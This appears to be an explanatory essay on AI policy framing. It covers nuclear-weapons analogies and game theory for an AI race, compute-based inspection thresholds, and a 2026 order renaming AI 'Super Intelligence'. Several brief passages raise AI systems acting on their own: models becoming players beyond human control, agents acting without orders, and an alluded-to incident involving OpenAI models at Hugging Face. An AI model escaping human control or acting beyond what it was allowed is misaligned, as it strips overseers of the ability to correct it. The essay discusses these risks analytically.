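Nuclear weapons are probably the comparison lawmakers know best, and strategists have theorized about them for eighty years. The columnist Andreas Kluth reviewed some of this theory in September 2026 in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. He starts with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who in 1953 likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. John F. Kennedy spoke of a nuclear sword of Damocles hanging over everyone on earth.

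Kluth pairs these images with three games from game theory. The table applies them to two countries deciding whether to slow AI development, using invented scores to rate the outcomes for one country from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Game | Both slow down | We race alone | They race alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

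In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 against 3 if the rival slows down, 2 against 1 if it races). Kluth writes that the players would do better to cooperate if they could trust each other. But in a single round trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its rival will slow down still gains by racing. The prospect of further rounds can help. Suppose each country slows down until the other cheats and then races in every later round, and let δ be the chance of another round each time. Slowing down is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation lasts only if δ ≥ ½. Kluth attributes the Cold War's stability to repeated play. He doubts that AI will be as stable, and one reason in this model is that δ would be low if the winner of the race could end the contest.

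He thinks Schelling's room, which corresponds to Chicken, fits AI better. In Chicken, the worst outcome is that both sides race, so each would slow down if it were sure the other wouldn't. Kluth hopes the United States and China can instead move to a Stag Hunt, where the best outcome is to slow down together and the obstacle really is a lack of trust.

Which game a lawmaker thinks the countries are playing depends on what they already believe about AI. Someone who thinks the loser of the race will live under the winner's domination will rank "they race alone" last, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who expects a reckless race to end in extinction will rank "both race" last, as in Chicken. If a country could lose control of its own system even without a rival, racing alone looks much less attractive. The nuclear comparison can't settle these beliefs, which are about alignment. It can also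 push people towards the race. Kluth quotes President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", which is how people talk about a strategic asset.

Kluth sees that the comparison fails because its scorpions, prisoners and drivers all stand for people who control a technology, while AI models may become players themselves. In his version of Schelling's room, the matches strike themselves and then build better matches. A treaty between two governments wouldn't bind a third player that neither controls. He concludes that people should always keep a human in the loop and go no faster than human speed. That is a sensible response to unreliable machines, but it follows more from his point about alignment than from the Cold War comparison.

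Kluth also wants mutual verification and coordinated regulation. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Maas warns that any such model carries its own analogy. An agency like the IAEA suggests inspections, one like the physics laboratory CERN suggests shared research, and one like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggests reports on the evidence.

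| Nuclear inspection (source) | AI inspection (target) | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make | Advanced chips | Largely: few companies can make them |
| Enrichment plants | Large data centres | Largely: they are hard to hide |
| The amount of material needed for a bomb | The computing power needed for a dangerous model | Partly: nobody knows the amount, and it changes |
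| Material that inspectors can weigh and seal | Trained weights | No: anyone who has them can copy them |
| A warhead, which waits for an order | An agent, which can act without one | No |

A bill in the US Congress shows how inspectors might use computing power to find large training runs. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 800 years to do this, and 10,000 such chips would need about a month, so a company would almost certainly need a data centre. But the trained weights of a model like Llama 3.1 405B fit on a portable drive, so inspectors who found the data centre a month late could miss the model.

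Any such threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less. The bill would have officials adjust it every year. Maas cites US export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s as a warning, because they treated the technology as far too static. Nuclear inspectors have this problem much less, because the physics of uranium doesn't change.

### "Super Intelligence"

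On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, that tells US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text. For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one in federal law. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private companies.

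A new name can frame a subject as strongly as an analogy can. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* cites a White House fact sheet for the official reason, which is that the new name conveys what the technology can really do. Trump also complains that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Hindustan Times reports a further aim, to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. Experts quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) doubt that the new name will do this.

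People have objected to the word "artificial" since the field began. Nautilus' *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Arthur Samuel worried it made the research sound phoney. The word also means made by people, as in artificial light, and that meaning matters to a legislator who has to decide who is responsible for a system. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, argues that the language of AI already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice.

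More practically, "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Since Bostrom's book, it has usually meant a hypothetical machine that far exceeds human abilities. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill with the 10²⁵ threshold, was introduced the week before the order. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Under the order, Super Intelligence also includes software that recommends films, so a congressional staffer who hears "ban superintelligence" could reasonably ask whether the ban covers ordinary software such as spam filters.

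Journalists already have to distinguish the two meanings of "superintelligence." When Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he wasn't using the word the way Trump does, as a name for AI.

The new name, "Super Intelligence", may confuse people. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports on a Census Bureau survey that now asks businesses about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Between consecutive rounds, the share answering that they did not know whether they used it rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering "no" fell by 3.9 points and "yes" barely moved. However, the published files don't show when the wording changed, and everyone in a round got the same questionnaire, so something else could have caused the rise.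 The bureau could test the effect of the wording by giving a random half of businesses the old version.

Few politicians have adopted the term. About one in twelve posts about AI by Republican politicians used it, according to a *Washington Post* count cited by IBTimes UK. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* reports that Trump announced in late November that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory.

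Sinha criticised the term the day before Trump signed the order, in response to Trump's speech to the United Nations the previous week. Sinha objects to the vocabulary of the whole field. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky called "intelligence" a suitcase word, because people pack reasoning, perception, learning, planning and self-awareness into it. A lawmaker who sees "super" in front of it can't tell which of these has improved. Sinha also objects to "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements. The word suggests a mind that normally sees the truth and has briefly lost it, whereas the model produces true and false sentences by the same process. A legislator misled by the word might expect a company to cure the fault as a doctor would.

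Sinha claims that such language distorts people's understanding and derails the law, and supports this with history and examples. The experiment on human-like wording found almost no effect on readers' opinions, which counts against the strongest version of the claim, at least when only a few verbs are changed. Sinha blames broken metaphors for both the hype and the fear of rogue machines. But a lawmaker could still be worried after hearing a metaphor-free account of what OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

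Words do have a direct effect in a statute's definitions section, where they determine what the law covers regardless of what anyone pictures. Sinha draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to suggest that AI has no single essence to define. Chess programs, chatbots and face recognition resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. If so, a law aimed at particular systems or harms should hold up better than one aimed at "AI", under either name.

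The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of Super Intelligence, which only Congress can enact. Arnold & Porter points out that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under every law that uses the current one.
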